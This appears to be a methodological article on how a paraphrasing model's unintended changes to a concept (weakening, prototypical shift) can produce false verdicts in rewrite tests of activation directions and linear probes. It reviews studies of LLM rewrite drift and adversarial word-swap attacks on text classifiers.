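# How undetected rewrite drift produces false verdicts about activation directions

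## What does a rewrite test of an activation direction measure?

An activation direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as anger or truthfulness. Researchers use these directions to monitor models and change their behaviour, so they need to know whether a direction tracks the concept itself or only wording that often appears with it. To find out, they can run a rewrite test, in which a second language model, the rewriter, changes the wording of a set of texts but keeps the concept. They then check whether the readings along the direction change. If the rewriter also changes the concept and nobody notices, researchers may reject a direction that tracks the concept or accept one that doesn't.

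### Activations, directions and projections

A language model processes a text by computing a large set of intermediate numbers, called activations, which it uses to produce its output. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms* explains them for general readers. The model splits the text into short pieces called tokens, and each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) mainly uses Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each list. Such a list is a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions. To get one point for a whole text, some researchers take the last token's activation and others average over the tokens.

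The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions in this space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch formalised it using counterfactual pairs and found such directions in the model LLaMA-2.

Researchers usually compute a direction from contrast pairs, each made up of a text that shows the concept and a counterpart that does not. They average the activations at one layer for each of the two sets of texts, then subtract one average from the other.

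direction = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues did a version of this for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). For each emotion, they had the model write twelve short stories on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, from the fiftieth token of each story on, and subtracted the average across emotions. Khan, Ather and colleagues instead used GoEmotions, an existing set of labelled texts (*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, 2026). Their anger direction is the mean activation for angry texts minus the average of the means for seven other emotions.

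The alternative is to train a probe, here a linear classifier that tells texts with the concept from texts without it, and to use its learned weights as the direction. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods, which can give different directions. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains that a difference of means estimates how activations move when the concept changes, if other factors are controlled. A probe's weights give the direction from which the concept is easiest to read, and that direction tilts away from other sources of variation in the activations. A rewrite test works on either kind of vector, but its result applies only to the vector tested, and another anger direction in the same model could behave differently.

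To score a new text, the researcher multiplies its activation by the direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This dot product is the text's projection. Khan and colleagues also divide it by the direction's length, which only changes the scale. Researchers take a higher projection to mean more of the concept, a convention that *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) states explicitly.

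The common measure of a direction's quality is the AUC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. How informative an AUC is depends on which texts without the concept are used, so *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) also tests detectors on hard negatives, texts that lack the concept but are closely related to it. For the concept of JSON, a data format, a hard negative is code that handles data structures but never mentions JSON.

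### Why a good score does not settle what the direction tracks

Suppose a probe separates "I am absolutely furious about this" from a neutral sentence. Keeman (2026) points out in *AIPsy-Affect* that this result fits equally well whether the probe detected anger or just the word "furious". Keeman objects that the emotion datasets recent interpretability work relies on all mark the emotion with emotion words. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) traces the problem to the datasets' purpose, which was to study how people express emotion.

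A difference of means contains every average difference between the two groups of texts, including unintended ones. Itai and colleagues raise this problem with earlier work on refusal, which took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless requests from another, so the two groups also differed in any other ways the datasets did.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a deliberate confound between concept and topic. For ten concepts, they built training sets in which about 90 percent of the examples came from a single cluster of topics. The resulting mean-based direction had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). When they added the mean-based direction to a model's activations to steer its output, the steering score was 46 percent lower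 than with a balanced training set. Few real datasets are that lopsided, so the experiment is stronger evidence of a confound's possible effect than of its usual effect.

Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that things unrelated to emotion sometimes changed the readings from their emotion vectors. They removed the main patterns of variation in neutral text from the vectors but still expected some dataset confounds to remain. Their "angry" vector raises the model's probability of writing "anger", "rage" and "fury", and also of a common swear word. Swearing is partly a sign of anger and partly a matter of register, and these words don't show which of the two the vector represents.

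One remedy is to hold the wording nearly fixed and vary the concept. Itai and colleagues used templates, asking who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and then asking the same about an invented novel. Their template-based directions changed the model's behaviour more than directions from separately sourced texts did. Keeman's battery has 192 vignettes without emotion words, each with a neutral twin. In one, a man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund; in the twin, the same family's papers show a balance up four percent. Sofroniew and colleagues varied only the number of milligrams in a message about taking Tylenol, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, and the emotion readings changed with the dose.

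### The rewrite test and its two verdicts

A rewrite test holds the concept fixed and changes a surface feature, meaning a property of wording, register, length or layout that can change while the concept stays the same. The researcher picks the feature, the rewriter changes it, and the researcher compares the projections onto the direction before and after. If the projections change, the researcher reaches a surface-bound verdict, meaning that the direction depends on surface features. If they don't, the researcher reaches an invariance verdict, meaning that the direction does not depend on the features that were changed, though it may still depend on others.

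Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested a kind of probe that other researchers had trained to tell test prompts from ordinary use. In the training data, the test prompts looked like benchmark questions and the ordinary ones looked like chat. Devbunova had the model DeepSeek-V3 recast ordinary user prompts as benchmark-style questions. The probe labelled none of the original chat prompts as tests, but 94.5 percent of the recast ones. Rewriting ordinary prompts in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect. So, judging by its classifications, the probe depended on layout and not on tone, as long as the recast prompts still counted as ordinary use.

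Some rewrite tests don't use a language model. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested a probe for correct answers by wrapping the answers in stock phrases such as "To be precise". The probe's AUC was 0.926 on reworded answers to unseen questions, and the paper concludes that the probe detects correctness rather than style. Adding a stock phrase is very unlikely to make a right answer wrong, but it also changes the style very little. A language model can turn slang into formal business prose, which is a much harder test of the direction, but it can also alter the content.

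### The arithmetic of a rewrite

A simple additive model shows what the test can and cannot recover:

projection = b × concept strength + g × surface feature + noise

Concept strength is how much of the concept a text contains, as graded by readers who do not see the projections. The coefficient b is how far the projection moves for each unit of concept strength, and g is how far it moves for each unit of the surface feature. If a direction does not respond to the surface feature, g = 0.

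Fel and colleagues write an activation as a sum of two concepts, each multiplied by its own direction, plus noise. If one is the concept under study and the other is the surface feature, the activation's dot product with the tested direction gives the equation above, where b is the tested direction's overlap with the concept's own direction and g is its overlap with the surface feature's. Confounded contrast pairs push g away from zero. For example, if the angry texts are also more informal, the difference of means is part anger and part informality. Fel and colleagues recover the concept's own direction only by assuming that the concept varies independently of everything else in the contrast data. Even then, g can differ from zero because the concept's direction and the surface feature's direction need not be at right angles.

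Now rewrite many texts and compare averages, so that the noise largely cancels:

change in projection = b × drift + g × change in surface feature

Drift is any unintended change in the concept during the rewrite. If there is no drift, the first term is zero and the change in projection gives g, the quantity the researcher wants.

Suppose a company receives angry emails from customers, all of them informal. Readers rate each email's anger from 0 to 10, and the average is 6. Informality is 1 for an informal email and 0 for a formal one. A researcher wants to test two directions. An email's projection is 2 × anger on direction A and 2 × anger + 3 × informality on direction B. A rewriter makes every email formal, and we assume for now that it does so faithfully, so the average anger stays at 6.

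| Direction | Original emails | Formal rewrites | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 0 | invariance (correct) |
| B | 15 | 12 | −3 | surface-bound (correct) |

The test has to compare each email's projection before and after rewriting. Suppose the company also has calm emails that are equally informal, and the rewriter makes those formal too. Every projection on B then falls by 3, so the ranking of angry above calm emails does not change, and the AUC is the same for the rewrites as for the originals. A researcher who looked only at those two AUCs would miss B's dependence on register.

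The table shows how each direction works and how much anger remained, but a real researcher sees only the last few columns. Even if the researcher knows that b is 2, a drop of 3 fits g = 3 with no drift and g = 0 with a loss of 1.5 points of anger equally well. It also fits every combination in between and many outside that range, because there is one equation with two unknowns, g and the drift. More emails would reduce the noise but wouldn't solve this problem.

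*Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (2026) proves a closely parallel result for generative models. If data have four yes-or-no attributes and every observed case has either all four or none, the data determine the total difference between the two groups but not how much each attribute contributes. The same problem arises with two attributes when a rewrite changes anger and register together.

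### Where the model is too simple

An activation is not necessarily the sum of separate contributions from each attribute of a text. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) fitted an additive model to the internal codes of three small language models, using text attributes such as negative sentiment and Mexican cuisine. The additive model explained 31.7 percent of the variance in the smallest language model, a version of GPT-2, and 47.6 percent in the largest, LLaMA-3.2 1B. Adding explicit interaction terms did not reliably improve the fit, and the paper attributes the unexplained variance to the encoder rather than to interactions between attributes. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) found that concepts in sentence embeddings often do combine additively, with some residue. The rewrite equation also requires less than either study tested, since only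 averages along one direction need to add up.

If they don't add up, b may depend on register. Suppose direction A's reading rose by 2 per point of anger in informal emails and by 1.5 in formal ones. Faithfully rewriting informal emails with 6 points of anger as formal ones would lower the reading from 12 to 9. The surface-bound verdict would still be right, but no single g would describe the dependence, because the drop would be larger for angrier emails.

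The other complication is the rewriter signature, which is any trace of the rewriter's own style that appears in all its output, whatever the instruction. A signature adds a term to the change in projection that comes from neither drift nor the surface feature under test. Devbunova found a similar problem in some of DeepSeek-V3's benchmark-style rewrites, which contained answer text that nobody had asked for. The probe labelled 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests with that text in place, and 94 or 95 percent after Devbunova removed it. The stray answers came with the question format and didn't appear in everything the rewriter produced, so they resemble a signature but aren't strictly one. Still, they lowered the result by at least 24 percentage points, which hid the effect of layout.

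Drift can take two forms. Weakening leaves less of the concept in the text, as when a formal rewrite turns a furious complaint into a disappointed one. Prototypical shift replaces the text's way of showing the concept with a more typical and often stronger one, as when a customer's icy sarcasm becomes openly stated outrage.

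## Do language models change the concept when asked to change only the wording?

Language models often change the concept when asked to change only the wording, though the size and direction of the change depend on the concept, the instruction and the model. Some of the best evidence comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), which used 86 essays that university students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert commented on each first draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

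### Human and model revisions of the same essays

The models worked under five instructions. Two asked for new content, either by finishing the essay from its first paragraph or by expanding on its ideas. The other three were to revise the essay, revise it for grammar, or make "minimal" edits. The paper describes minimal edits as necessary corrections only, but the prompt in its appendix requests a full rewrite ("Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count"), so it resembles the instructions in a rewrite test more than the word "minimal" suggests.

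Abdulhai and colleagues used embedding models to measure how far each essay moved when it was revised. These models turn a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. Revisions by all three language models moved the essays farther and in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essays.

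Embeddings also reflect style, so distance alone doesn't prove that the meaning changed, but some of the paper's examples show that it did. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that the country might not be ready for the technology. Claude Haiku, given the grammar instruction, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. This reverses the student's reason, so the sentence no longer works as an argument against the cars.

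The expert's comments may account for some of this, because they could ask for changes of substance. On one embedding, grammar edits by Gemini and gpt-5-mini moved the essays by 0.012 and 0.013 without the comments, compared with 0.033 and 0.042 with them. This is reassuring for proofreading, but a rewrite test has to change the wording a lot, so it can't rely on proofreading. On a second embedding, again without comments, grammar edits by Gemini and gpt-5-mini moved the essays by 0.039 and 0.051, while the "minimal" rewrites moved them by 0.347 and 0.240, roughly nine and five times as far.

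The models also made the vocabulary more emotional. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words that a standard lexicon links to particular emotions. The students' revisions typically changed each category by less than 5 percent, while the models' general revisions raised the share of positive words by 37 to 54 percent and of negative words by 24 to 38 percent. Those revisions also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, which made the essays less personal. The word counts are limited evidence of strengthening, because one blunt sentence can be angrier than a paragraph full of emotion words, and nobody graded how strongly the essays expressed anything.

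### Offensive language gets weaker

For *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 599 expressions, many of them slurs, and found 23,347 sentences on the web that contained them. GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased each sentence three times. The prompt contained only an instruction to paraphrase the sentence, with nothing about tone. Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics labelled a sample of originals and paraphrases on a four-level scale, without knowing which were which.

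| Label of the original | Average change after paraphrase | Largest possible fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1, formal or polite | +0.16 | 0 and 3 |
| 2, informal | −0.38 | 1 and 2 |
| 3, derogatory | −0.87 | 2 and 1 |
| 4, taboo | −1.7 | 3 and 0 |

The averages for taboo and derogatory sentences probably overstate the weakening somewhat. Taboo is the highest level, so a taboo sentence can only stay there or drop. Labels are also noisy, and a sentence that got an extreme label from one reader by chance would tend to get a milder one from the next, even if no model had rewritten it. The same noise could explain the small rise for polite sentences. It is less likely to explain the drop for informal sentences, which had two levels above them and only one below but still fell on average. So the weakening is very likely real, even if 1.7 levels is too high for taboo language.

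In one example, a question about HIV risk opens by addressing the reader with a homophobic slur. Two of the three paraphrases replaced the slur with "individual" and the third dropped it, but all three kept the question. This counts as drift if the direction under test is meant to represent offensive language, because the paraphrases removed that concept, but not if it is meant to represent medical questions. A score for overall similarity of meaning might not distinguish these two cases.

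GPT-4o-mini openly refused only 232 of about 70,000 requests. It answered the rest with fluent paraphrases that were often milder than the originals, so refusals would not have alerted a researcher to the problem.

### Sentiment moves both ways

Offensive language is a special case, because developers train models to avoid it. Models change sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text sounds, less predictably. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had open models improve arguments from several collections, including the same essays about self-driving cars. After they excluded two small models whose output was barely legible, the remaining models made the texts in every English collection less positive, but made a set of very short German arguments much more positive.

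Averages hid much of the change in sentiment. For their main rewriter, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Huber and Niklaus counted a text as shifted if its sentiment score changed by more than 20 percent of its original value. By this measure, about 46 percent of texts became more negative and 27 percent more positive, but the average score, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell only from 0.13 to 0.11.

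The mean change in score was +629 percent and the median was −15 percent. Some originals may have scored close to zero, so that even a small change was an enormous percentage of the original score. This explanation is likelier than the paper's, which is that positive shifts are rare but strong, because the average score fell.

On the essays about self-driving cars, these results point in a different direction from those of Abdulhai and colleagues, who found that positive words increased more than negative ones. The results don't contradict each other, because the two teams used different rewriters and instructions, and one counted words while the other ran a sentiment classifier. But a researcher could not use the two papers to predict the direction of drift in a new test, even on the same essays.

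Both teams also asked for better essays, which is a looser request than asking only for new wording. Improving an argument may justify changing its tone. The paraphrases of offensive sentences are closer to a test of rewording alone in this respect, because nobody asked GPT-4o-mini to improve them.

### Rewrites are more alike than the originals

Several studies measured how much texts differ from one another before and after rewriting. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rephrase or polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer-science papers, all from before ChatGPT. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing. The variance of that score fell by 21 to 50 percent in the cases where the drop was statistically significant.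 But when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by 23 percent, though this fell just short of significance on the paper's main test.

Complexity is a surface feature in most rewrite tests, so this result does not show that any concept drifted. Sourati and colleagues came closer to showing drift in their next experiment, where they trained classifiers to predict authors' traits, such as age group, gender, personality and political affiliation, from their writing. They then ran the same classifiers on rewritten versions. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, fell for every trait. For age group it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 that guessing would give. For the other traits it fell by 0.05 to 0.07 and stayed above chance.

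After rewriting, the classifiers' errors skewed toward labelling authors as older, male or Democratic, and as having stronger moral concerns and less empathy than they had reported. Since the authors had not changed, the rewriters must have altered cues that the classifiers relied on. Those cues could have been part of what the texts expressed or only part of their style, and a rewrite test of an activation direction has the same ambiguity.

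Sourati and colleagues also compared the use of particular kinds of words before and after rewriting. In the originals, women used more negative emotion words than men, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Rewriting reduced this gap to 0.09, which was no longer significant. Women also used more social words, and that gap shrank only from 0.36 to 0.28. People who scored high on neuroticism used more negative emotion words, with a correlation of 0.19 before rewriting and 0.20 after. So a rewriter can nearly eliminate one difference in negative emotion words between groups of writers and preserve another.

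However, some of the paper's "erased" differences barely changed. The paper counts a link as lost when it stops being statistically significant, even if the correlation hardly moves, as with extraversion and pronouns (0.064 to 0.055). The gender gap in negative emotion words is a much better example of a real loss.

Rewriting also removes some, but not all, traces of a writer's native language. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), Utami and Sasano trained classifiers to tell which of eight groups, such as American, British, Chinese or Korean authors, wrote an English abstract. Qwen3-14B, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o then rewrote 1,200 abstracts under three prompts, which ranged from light proofreading to full improvement of fluency. To avoid testing a model on its own style, they never ran a classifier on text rewritten by the model it was built on. F1 fell by 0.146 to 0.354 after rewriting,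 depending on the period of the abstracts, the classifier and the rewriter.

GPT-4o's rewriting removed most signs of British English. In the oldest abstracts, one classifier recognised 56 percent of the British texts before the rewrite and 11 percent afterwards. It also labelled many rewritten texts from other groups as American. Chinese abstracts remained easier to recognise: the classifier identified 53 percent of them after the rewrite, down from 92 percent, and its Chinese labels were correct more often than before. Utami and Sasano conclude that rewriting removes many of the Chinese features but leaves the most distinctive ones.

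They explain the change mainly as a pull toward American English, but their figures only partly support this. After rewriting, about two-thirds of the abstracts that the classifier labelled American came from other groups, up from two-fifths. But more than half of those it labelled Korean also came from other groups, up from about a fifth. GPT-4o has no obvious tendency to write like a Korean researcher, so it seems more likely that the rewrites shared features that the classifier happened to associate with both groups, which would be a rewriter signature.

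Rewriting can also make texts more alike in one property but not in another. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini revised 1,375 student essays and GPT-5 scored their structure. The variance in the essays' cohesion fell by 70 to 78 percent, while the variance in how many perspectives they considered rose.

None of this proves a prototypical shift. Suppose four angry emails have anger scores of 3, 5, 7 and 9, for an average of 6. Rewrites that score 5, 6, 6 and 7 are more alike and just as angry on average. Two other sets of rewrites could have the same narrow spread, one less angry than the originals (2, 3, 3 and 4) and one angrier (8, 9, 9 and 10). A measure of variety gives the same result for all three sets. Even the angriest set might not be more typical of angry emails, since a writer can make a sarcastic email harsher and keep the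 sarcasm.

### Do rewrites become more typical examples?

If a rewriter has preferred ways of expressing things, repeated rewriting should make them easier to see. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by having a model paraphrase a human-written text, then its own paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. The texts settled into a small set of recurring versions, even though a passage can be worded in many ways. The paper compares these versions to attractors, the states that a physical system settles into over time. This happened across different models, prompts and lengths of text. Switching between prompts or between models disrupted the pattern only slightly.

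This is strong evidence that rewriters favour certain wordings, but the wording that repeated rewriting settles into need not be a typical example of a concept. An angry email could become a stock complaint, which would be a prototypical shift, or a polite request, which would be weakening. It could also settle into a fixed wording that is exactly as angry as the original. Also, most rewrite tests use a single round, and 15 rounds exaggerate the effect of one.

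Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write essays from the topic alone and compared them with the original and revised essays. The revised essays had moved toward the structure of the model's own essays, though not in a straight line, and had some features found in neither of the other groups. This shift is toward what is typical of the model, which may not be what readers consider typical of a concept.

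*Reading with Intent* (2025) describes a version of Llama trained to rewrite texts so that they express a chosen emotion. Human judges found the emotion easier to recognise in the model's versions than in the original human texts. Of the results here, this one most resembles a prototypical shift. But the model was instructed to express that emotion, so making it clearer was success at the task rather than drift. The emotion could also have been easier to recognise because it was stronger, more typically expressed, or both, and the comparison doesn't separate these.

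To show a prototypical shift directly, a study would need to give a rewriter a neutral instruction and have readers grade both concept strength and typicality before and after the rewrite. None of the studies above did this, and none graded sarcasm before and after a neutral paraphrase, even though a rewriter might well replace sarcasm with something more explicit. There is direct evidence of weakening from human readers, but the evidence for prototypical shift is indirect, so the shift is best treated as a plausible error of unknown frequency.

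### Instructions, source texts and newer rewriters

A careful instruction may reduce drift. GPT-4o-mini's prompt gave no guidance about tone, and the model might have softened the offensive sentences less if told to keep their tone. Ferrara and colleagues used only one prompt, so we don't know how much less.

There is some evidence that the same model can make the same essays more alike or less alike, depending on the prompt. Inoshita and colleagues compared a bare request to improve the essay with one that told GPT-5-mini to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments. The bare request reduced the variety in how deeply the essays argued, and the more specific request reversed that loss. The specific request also asked for new content, though, so it would be no use in a rewrite test, where only the wording should change.

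How much a rewrite changes a text can also depend on whether a person or a model wrote the original. In *DSIPA*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) detected machine-written text by asking a model to rewrite texts with less emotion. The sentiment of human-written texts changed more than that of machine-written texts. This isn't drift, because the prompt asked for the change. But if neutral rewrites behave similarly, a researcher who finds little drift when testing a rewriter on model-written stories could still get a lot of it on emails written by people. Model-written texts are common in this field. For example, the model that Sofroniew and colleagues studied wrote the stories they used to derive its emotion vectors.

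The cause of the drift is less clear. Ferrara and colleagues point to the training that teaches models to avoid harmful language. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on people's ratings rewards text that most readers find convincing, which could explain why the revised essays became both more emotional and more analytical. Sourati and colleagues add that models first learn to produce likely text, which favours common patterns over rare ones. These explanations predict different drift. Safety training could explain why a model softens a slur, but it doesn't obviously explain why one would soften grief. A preference for common patterns could turn either into a stock phrase. None of the three papers tested its explanation, for example by comparing the same model before and after the relevant training.

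Most of the rewriters in these studies are also old for late 2026. The evidence on lost variety comes partly from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and the evidence on offensive language comes from GPT-4o-mini alone. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), by Yue and Vance, used Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 to label toxic comments, but none of the studies that measured drift used a model of that generation. Newer models may follow an instruction to preserve tone more closely, but they may also have stronger stylistic tendencies of their own. Among the three models that revised the essays on self-driving cars, the newest, gpt-5-mini, moved them farthest under the general instruction, and the oldest, Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved them least. Three models from three companies are too few to establish a trend, but this result gives no reason to assume that newer models rewrite more faithfully.

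## How does a weakened concept make a direction look tied to surface features?

Suppose the rewriter in the email example makes every angry email formal, as instructed, but also lowers readers' average anger rating from 6 to 4.5. Direction A responds only to anger, at 2 units per point, so its average projection falls from 12 to 9. Direction B, which also responds to informality, fell by the same 3 units when the rewrites were faithful. A researcher who assumes the anger is unchanged will wrongly conclude that A depends on register.

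B's score now falls from 15 to 9. The change of register causes half of the fall, and the lost anger causes the other half. The surface-bound verdict is right for B, but a researcher who attributes the whole fall to register will estimate g as 6 instead of 3. If they then correct for register by adding 6 to the score of every formal email, a formal email with 6 points of anger will score 18, while an equally angry informal email scores 15.

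Drift doesn't have to be extreme to cause this. A loss of 1.5 points is 15 percent of a scale from 0 to 10. In the study by Ferrara and colleagues, derogatory sentences dropped by 29 percent of their scale, though noisy labels probably account for some of the drop.

### What happens to the AUC

Many researchers report an AUC, which compares two groups, instead of average projections, so the example needs the company's calm emails again. Readers rate these at 3 on average, because even a polite complaint shows some irritation, and the rewriter makes them formal without changing how angry they are. We also assume that the projections in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. On direction A, the angry emails average 12 and the calm ones 6, so the gap is two standard deviations.

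For two normal groups with the same spread, the AUC depends only on that gap:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the gap between the group averages in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) gives a short proof. The difference between a randomly drawn angry score and a randomly drawn calm score, angry minus calm, is also normal. Its average is the gap between the group averages, and its variance is the sum of the two variances, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of either group. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(d / √2).

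Real projections are rarely exactly normal, but the formula still works fairly well. In *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, Austin and Steyerberg (2012) tested a version that allows unequal spreads, using age to predict death within 30 days in 9,298 heart attack patients. The formula gave an AUC of 0.760, and the actual AUC was 0.759. In their simulations, it was least accurate on heavily skewed data.

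Weakening the concept cuts the gap on direction A from 6 units to 3, so d falls from 2 to 1 and the AUC from 0.92 to 0.76. A drop that large would make A look tied to surface features, even though A doesn't depend on them at all.

Direction B's AUC also falls from 0.92 to 0.76. Faithful rewrites would have lowered the projections of angry and calm emails equally and left the AUC at 0.92, so the whole drop comes from lost anger, even though direction B does depend on register. In other cases, surface dependence can lower AUC, for example if register affects the projections of angry emails more than those of calm ones.

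It can also happen if the researcher rewrites only the angry emails and compares them with the original calm ones. Then A's AUC after weakening and B's AUC after a faithful rewrite are both 0.76. Mixing sources like this is risky for other reasons too. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes for a prompt's intent on datasets left out of their training. One probe had an average AUC of 0.844 within individual datasets but an AUC of only 0.747 on the pooled data, because scores from different datasets were not comparable.

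Weakening also lowers the AUC most for the directions that respond most to the concept. A poor direction might move by only 0.5 units per point of anger, with the same standard deviation of 3. Its AUC would fall from 0.64 to 0.57, a loss of 0.07 compared with A's 0.16. A researcher who chose the direction whose AUC changed less would pick the worse one.

### Fixed thresholds

A monitor flags a text when its score is above a threshold. Suppose the researcher sets the threshold halfway between the two group averages on the original emails, at 9 for direction A and 12 for direction B, and doesn't change it afterward. The table shows the results for equal numbers of angry and calm emails.

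| Direction and emails | Angry average | Calm average | AUC | Angry emails flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, originals | 12 | 6 | 0.92 | 84% | 84% |
| A, angry emails weakened | 9 | 6 | 0.76 | 50% | 67% |
| A, both groups weakened | 9 | 3 | 0.92 | 50% | 74% |
| B, originals | 15 | 9 | 0.92 | 84% | 84% |
| B, faithful rewrites | 12 | 6 | 0.92 | 50% | 74% |
| B, angry emails weakened | 9 | 6 | 0.76 | 16% | 57% |

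An equal downward shift in both groups doesn't change the AUC, but the threshold stays fixed, so more angry emails fall below it. This happens to B under faithful rewrites and to A if the rewriter lowers the anger in both groups by 1.5 points. The two cases match in every column except for the starting level of the averages. A researcher couldn't use any statistic computed from the projections alone to determine that one direction depends on register and the other doesn't.

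A fixed threshold can also make a small loss look like a large one. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 3, weakening the angry emails would center their scores on the old threshold and cut the share that A flags from 99.9 to 50 percent. But the scores would keep nearly all their information. The AUC would fall only from almost 1 to 0.98, and a new threshold at 7.5 would flag 93 percent of the weakened emails.

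*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on correct and incorrect versions of medical facts. With a fixed threshold, accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.74 on textbook wording and from 0.54 to 0.68 on other registers. The paper concludes that a threshold tuned on one register does not carry over to another even where the AUC does, but it also reports that accuracy broadly followed the AUC.

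A fixed threshold is reasonable for testing a monitor. *Latent Undertow* uses one on purpose, to measure how a probe performs when someone deploys it on new data without recalibrating it. But accuracy at an old threshold is weak evidence about whether the direction depends on surface features.

### When calm emails come back angrier

A rewriter can also add the concept to texts that are meant to lack it. "Thanks, but it still doesn't work" might become "I must express my dissatisfaction that this issue remains unresolved", which is both more formal and more annoyed. Suppose this raises the anger in the calm emails from 3 to 4.5, while the angry ones stay at 6. The calm emails' average reading on direction A then rises from 6 to 9. The AUC again falls from 0.92 to 0.76, and the share of calm emails that A wrongly flags rises from 16 to 50 percent. The researcher concludes that formality itself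 raises the reading, which is the opposite of the conclusion drawn from the weakened angry emails.

If both things happen at once, the two groups meet at 4.5 and A's AUC is 0.5, so a good direction appears to do no better than chance. The average change across all the emails is zero, because the angry ones fall by 3 and the calm ones rise by 3. A researcher who looked only at that average would reach an invariance verdict, which is correct for A but not supported by the test.

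There is less evidence for added anger than for weakening. The closest evidence is that general revisions raised the share of negative words in student essays, as Abdulhai and colleagues found, but word counts are only a rough measure of anger. Still, when a test rewrites texts meant to lack the concept, as Devbunova's does, researchers have to consider that the rewriter may have added it.

### The same error in research on adversarial text

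Researchers studying text classifiers made this mistake on a large scale before anyone ran rewrite tests with today's language models. An adversarial attack is a program that swaps words in a text until the classifier's output changes. The swaps are supposed to preserve the meaning, so researchers count each changed output as a failure of the classifier.

Adversarial rewrites that were meant to preserve a text's meaning often changed it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review that praised "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". An attack called TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's answer went from positive to negative. Most readers would probably also judge the rewritten review to be negative.

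Morris and colleagues asked people how much they agreed that the attacks' changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 means "agree". The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for another attack. The researchers then raised TextFooler's minimum similarity scores for words and sentences and added a grammar checker. The ratings rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate against BERT, a standard language model of the time, fell from 85–95 percent to 5–15 percent across five datasets. Also in 2020, *Elephant in the Room* found that most attacks fooled their target classifiers but often failed to preserve the original label.

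Some of the successes lost under stricter limits may have been valid, because the limits also leave an attack fewer words to choose from. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that these limits exclude some swaps that people had judged acceptable. Even so, their own estimate is harsher, concluding that 96 to 99 percent of successful attacks on BERT did not preserve meaning.

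That figure depends on a strict standard. Hauser and colleagues had people rate individual word swaps, and counted an attack as valid only if every swap in it passed. For TextFooler, 24 percent of swaps passed when people saw them in context. At that rate, an attack with three swaps has about a 1.4 percent chance of being valid, if each swap passes or fails independently.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) used a much looser standard, counting an altered review as valid if people still gave it the original label, positive or negative. The 378 participants did so for 72 percent of the altered reviews, and labelled 89 percent of the unaltered ones correctly. Allowing for the usual rate of disagreement, the attacks changed or blurred the sentiment of perhaps one review in six. For two of the nine attacks, participants did little better than guessing.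 For TextFooler, they still chose the original label 86 percent of the time, even though Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4 percent of its successful attacks are valid.

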